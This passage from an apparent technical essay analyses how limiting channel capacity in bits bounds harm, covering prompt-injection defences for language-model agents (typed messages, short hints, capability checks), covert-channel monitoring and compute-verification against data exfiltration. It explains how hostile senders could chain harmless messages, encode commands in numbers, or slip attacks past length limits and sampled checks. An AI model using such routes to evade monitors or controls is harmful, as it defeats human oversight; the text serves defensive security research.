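If the hospital uses the cart only at the top of the stairs, ε is 25% and the bound exceeds 100%, even though the message still has only 3 bits. A receiver with just two messages, "go" and "stop", would be no safer there, so one bit is enough to cause harm. In general, if any single message is certain to cause harm, ε is at least 1/K and Kε is at least 1. Reducing K helps only if it removes the dangerous message.

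### Several messages in a row

The limits add up over repeated messages if the receiver has no memory and earlier messages don't change the situations it meets. With eight symbols and an ε of one in a million, the limit is 0.0008% per message. The cart receives 36,000 messages an hour, so the hourly limit is about 29%. Reducing the hourly limit to 0.1% would require an ε of about 3.5 in a billion.

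A moving cart makes the second condition hard to meet, because each message affects where the cart goes next. The sender might use a hundred harmless messages to bring it to the stairs and one more to send it down. The hospital would have to measure ε over whole journeys, or keep the cart away from the stairs.

If the receiver remembers earlier messages, the designer has to treat the whole series as one long message, because messages that are harmless alone can be dangerous together. With Armstrong and O'Rourke's two oracles, suppose each of the 32 possible half-answers is harmless, but one of the 1,024 pairs is dangerous. Testing single halves would give ε = 0 and a bound of zero, while testing random pairs would give ε = 1/1,024 and the correct bound of 100%. For a planner with memory and an ε of one in a million over whole series, the bound reaches 100% within 0.7 seconds, after seven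 of the cart's symbols (21 bits).

### Typed messages between language models

Agents built on language models risk prompt injection when they read bug reports, emails or reviews from strangers. Privilege separation divides the work between a quarantined agent, which reads the untrusted text but cannot act, and a privileged agent, which acts but does not read that text. In the strictest version, the privileged agent can pass along what the quarantined agent wrote but never sees the contents. This stops planted instructions from reaching the privileged agent, but it also stops that agent from learning what is in a bug report.

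*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2026) lets the quarantined agent return one or more whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes-or-no values or choices from a fixed set, but no free text. Since a long series of numbers could spell out a text, the design also calls for a small limit on the length of lists.

They built three agents:

- A shopping agent searches WebShop, a simulated store with about 1.2 million products. The quarantined agent turns each customer review into two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The privileged agent sees the median of each score and the number of reviews.
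- A calendar agent arranges meetings by email. The quarantined agent turns the other person's emails into a list of one-hour slots. It puts the description of the meeting in a sealed variable.
- A bug-fixing agent works on real bug reports from SWE-bench Lite, a set of problems from open-source software. The quarantined agent returns the type of bug, the likely size of the fix and a list of suspicious places in the code. Another model, which sees only this list and the code, proposes three repair plans. A judge that has read the bug report picks one by number.

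The table gives the share of ordinary tasks that each agent completed and the share of attacks that succeeded:

| Agent | Model | Version | Tasks completed | Attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | Undefended | 21.8% | 31.7% |
| Shopping | GPT-4o | Typed messages | 22.4% | 0.0% |
| Calendar | GPT-4o | Undefended | 90.0% | 63.0% |
| Calendar | GPT-4o | Typed messages | 91.0% | 0.0% |
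| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | Undefended | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | Typed messages | 45.0% | 0.0% |

Typed messages stopped every attack in these tests. They did not reduce performance in the two simpler tasks, but they reduced the number of successful repairs in the bug-repair task by about a third. Jacob and colleagues attribute that drop to the typed fields leaving out the natural-language detail in bug reports.

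The small number of bits can't explain all of this success. Two scores from 0 to 10 have 121 combinations, or about 6.9 bits per review. But suppose the bug-fixing agent works on 2,000 files of 1,000 lines each, and its message lists five places in the code:

| Field | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Type of bug | 52 | 5.7 |
| Size of the fix | 3 | 1.6 |
| File, for each of five places | 2,000 | 54.8 |
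| Role in the bug, for each place | 8 | 15.0 |
| First and last line, for each place | 1,000 each | 99.7 |
| Choice of repair plan | 3 | 1.6 |
| Total | | 178.4 |

With 178 bits, the Kε bound gives no protection unless ε is below about 1 in 10⁵³. The agent resists planted instructions because it uses line numbers only to find lines of code. If it converted the numbers into letters and followed the resulting text, the same 178 bits could carry a short command.

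The receiver matters just as much when the message is short. In the shopping agent, one hostile review has little effect on the medians. If five reviews have support scores of 9, 8, 8, 7 and 3, replacing the 9 with a 0 lowers the median from 8 to 7. If a hospital's infusion pump instead used the two numbers as a dose and a rate, the same 6.9 bits could kill a patient.

Jacob and colleagues also exclude attacks that mislead the privileged agent without giving it a new task. A false score can make it buy a poor product, and a false line number can send it to the wrong code. In the cart example, the message "clear path" is correctly typed even when the cart is at the top of the stairs. The 0% figures therefore measure only resistance to planted instructions. To limit harm, a designer also has to count bad decisions caused by false information.

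The count also needs to include the sealed variable. The calendar agent copies the meeting's description into the user's calendar without reading it. Unless the system keeps that field sealed, the same agent could read the text if it consults the calendar before the next meeting, so the limit would hold for the first request but fail for the second.

### Limiting what the receiver can do

A typed gate can also control an agent's actions. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) describes one that lets through only requests on a declared list D and turns everything else into a refusal. The refusal is also a possible message, so each request carries at most log₂(|D| + 1) bits. With 15 permitted requests, that is 4 bits. If one of the 15 is "delete all records", the agent can still do damage within that limit, and removing that request would reduce the risk more than halving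 the list while keeping it.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system that tracks untrusted data, hides some of it from the agent's planner and enforces policies on the agent's actions. The paper uses AgentDojo, whose tasks include making reservations, sending messages and moving money, to examine whether the policies stop attacks and how much they hinder ordinary work. As Jacob and colleagues note, the paper also suggests returning yes-or-no values and fixed choices to the planner, but does not test this.

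*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) goes further and has the compiler enforce the rules. The agent writes its actions as a Scala program, and the compiler rejects any program that uses a file, network connection or tool without permission. Hostile text can still influence the agent, but if the compiler and its libraries work correctly, the probability of a forbidden action is zero whatever message the agent receives. Even a channel with unlimited capacity therefore cannot cause one.

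This is stronger than any limit in bits, but it covers only actions that somebody has forbidden. For example, Odersky and colleagues describe an agent that compares confidential contracts and writes a summary to a file. The compiler can stop it from sending the contracts elsewhere, but the summary could still be wrong.

### Hints of a hundred characters

*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) allows a little free text because it is more useful than typed fields. An Explore Agent reads the untrusted data and sends short hints to a Safe Agent, which carries out the task. The Explore Agent also sees what the Safe Agent has done so far, so a hint needs to contain only what the Safe Agent is missing for its next step. Hints could be at most 100 characters long in two of the tests and 200 in AgentDojo. A detector also blocked suspicious hints, and the Safe Agent was instructed to distrust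 hints.

| Benchmark | Model | Design | Tasks completed | Attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench with attacks | GPT-5.2 | Undefended | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| SWE-bench with attacks | GPT-5.2 | No messages allowed | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SWE-bench with attacks | GPT-5.2 | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Undefended | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0.0% |
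| AgentDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent | GPT-5.2 | Undefended | 95.0% | 10.0% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent | GPT-5.2 | Twin Agent | 95.0% | 3.3% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Undefended | 96.7% | 26.7% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Twin Agent | 93.3% | 3.3% |

CaMeL, an earlier design that makes its plan before reading untrusted data, completed about 35% of AgentDojo tasks in its own paper. Hu and colleagues gave CaMeL fewer retries to save computation. With Twin Agent, the share of tasks completed in AgentDojo's Slack messaging environment fell from 90.5% to 66.7%, a drop that isn't visible in its AgentDojo average.

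On the bug reports, short hints preserved the agent's usefulness far better than typed fields did. Jacob and colleagues' agent, which used typed fields, lost 23 percentage points compared with its undefended version. Twin Agent, which used short hints, gained 1.3 points, or about three tasks out of 232, but cost roughly twice as much to run.

Twin Agent was less secure against attacks designed for it, which succeeded in 11 of 232 tasks, or 4.7%. Hu and colleagues reran those 11 tasks five times each, and none of the 55 attempts succeeded. This suggests that the original successes were partly random, but the reruns are still compatible with an attack success rate of about 5%. If each attack has an independent 4.7% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 attacks succeeds is 91%.

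A 100-character hint written with the 95 printable characters on an English keyboard can carry about 657 bits. Three characters can carry about 20 bits, the point at which the bound in the earlier table stops giving any protection. The Kε bound therefore gives no useful limit for Twin Agent, and the evidence for its security is entirely empirical. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the design has no formal guarantee.

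With limits ranging from 50 to 200 characters, longer hints improved the agent's performance but also made attacks more successful. This supports limiting the length of hints. But the reminder and the detector each improved security too, so the design's security can't be credited to the length limit alone. A future attack that fits into 50 characters would also defeat the design without exceeding its limit.

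### Counting only what the receiver could not predict

Counting all possible 100-character strings exaggerates what a sensible hint can do, because most of them are gibberish. A reader of the post on text compression suggests measuring a message by how much it surprises the receiver. If a trusted model assigns "yes" a 90% probability, a "yes" from a stronger, untrusted model counts as log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.15 bits, and a "no" counts as 3.32 bits. A limit of 10 bits would allow 65 expected answers or three unexpected ones.

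The earlier proof adapts easily. Let q(m) be the probability with which the trusted model itself would write message m, and let ε be its rate of harm when it writes its own messages. Then ε = Σ q(m) h(m), so

h(m) ≤ ε / q(m) = 2^(surprise in bits) × ε.

If ε is one in a million and the surprise is at most 10 bits, the chance of harm is again at most 0.1%. This version can cover ordinary text, and the designer can measure ε by running the trusted model alone. But a 25-token hint that averages 2 bits of surprise per token would total 50 bits, which is still far too many for a useful guarantee.

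The limit must apply to every message. *To Limit Impact, Limit KL-Divergence* proposes limiting an AI's divergence from a base policy, which is an average. If harm has a probability of one in a million under the base policy, a limit of 10 bits on this average would let a hostile policy raise that probability to about 55%, because the hostile policy could behave normally the rest of the time.

A similar count could help countries or companies verify agreements about computing. The 2026 proposal *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* considers a data centre whose owner, the prover, has promised to run only certain workloads. All traffic passes through a verifier-controlled device, which records cryptographic commitments to the encrypted data so that the prover cannot change it later. The verifier then picks outputs at random and challenges the prover to show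 that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts them well.

If the permitted computation assigns probability p to an output, log₂(1/p) bits of that output are unexplained. At most 2^B outputs can have B or fewer unexplained bits, because each has a probability of at least 2^(−B) and the probabilities add up to at most 1. An undeclared workload can therefore pass at most B bits through these outputs. If a data centre produces a billion tokens a day and the verifier's calculation gives each token a probability of 25%, up to 250 megabytes a day remain unexplained. At 99%, the figure falls to 1.8 megabytes.

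Better recomputation would shrink this further. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* reports that common inference software gives repeatable results if the verifier has the right information about the original run. The prover may want to keep its data secret, so the proposal offers three ways to recompute an output. The prover can do it inside an enclosure that the verifier controls, the verifier can do it inside one that the prover controls, or the prover can supply a zero-knowledge proof. Zero-knowledge proofs are too slow to be practical for now. Rinberg and colleagues put the time they take at hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for a model of Llama 2's size.

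The proposal is a plan for a prototype and has no measured results yet. How well it works also depends on how often the verifier checks outputs. If the verifier checks 1% of outputs, a prover who cheats on 500 has a 99.3% chance of having at least one of them checked, but a prover who cheats on ten has a 90% chance of having none checked.

As with stolen weights, the limit is useful against harm that requires many bits. Sending out a secretly trained model at 1.8 megabytes a day would take a long time. But the limit would not block the answer to "does this weapon design work?", which takes only one bit.

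The verifier also has to capture all the traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that taps the network for this purpose, but does not address computers the prover never declared.

### Measuring the receiver and counting the channels

For any given system, two measurements would largely settle whether a limit in bits limits harm. The first is ε. If a receiver does no harm in N independent random tests, then ε is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. Showing that a 10-bit message can cause harm at most 0.1% of the time therefore takes about 3 million harmless tests. A 20-bit message requires about 3 billion, and Twin Agent's 657 bits would require more tests than anyone could run.

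Three million tests come to about 3,000 for each of the 1,024 messages. Using the bound therefore takes almost as many tests as testing every message, but a small K makes it feasible to test them all. For the cart, the hospital can prove more by checking the planner's eight rules in every kind of situation. The experiments on language-model agents measured how often particular attacks succeeded, which doesn't determine ε.

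The tests should count bad decisions as harm, as well as planted instructions. For the shopping agent, this includes poor purchases it makes after receiving false scores. If the agent remembers earlier messages, the tests should cover whole tasks. They should also include the rare situations in which an ordinary action becomes dangerous.

The second measurement is a full count of the channels between sender and receiver. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) argues that any claim about a hidden channel needs a figure for its capacity. Its monitor keeps a running account of what leaves an agent, including encodings that no filter recognises, and the paper tests the remaining capacity with a set of hostile encoders. The amount those encoders get through is a lower bound on that capacity, so the designer still has to derive an upper bound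 from the system's design.

A red team could then check both figures at once. The designer would publish K and ε for a system with a 10-bit channel, and the red team would take full control of the sender. If harm clearly exceeded Kε over many trials, either the sender had a route that nobody had counted or the tests had missed situations that matter. Geometric information flow might help find such a route by showing which text influenced the harmful action. If skilled teams repeatedly failed to exceed the bound, that would be good evidence that the limit works for that receiver. The designer would have to repeat the test after giving the receiver a new tool.
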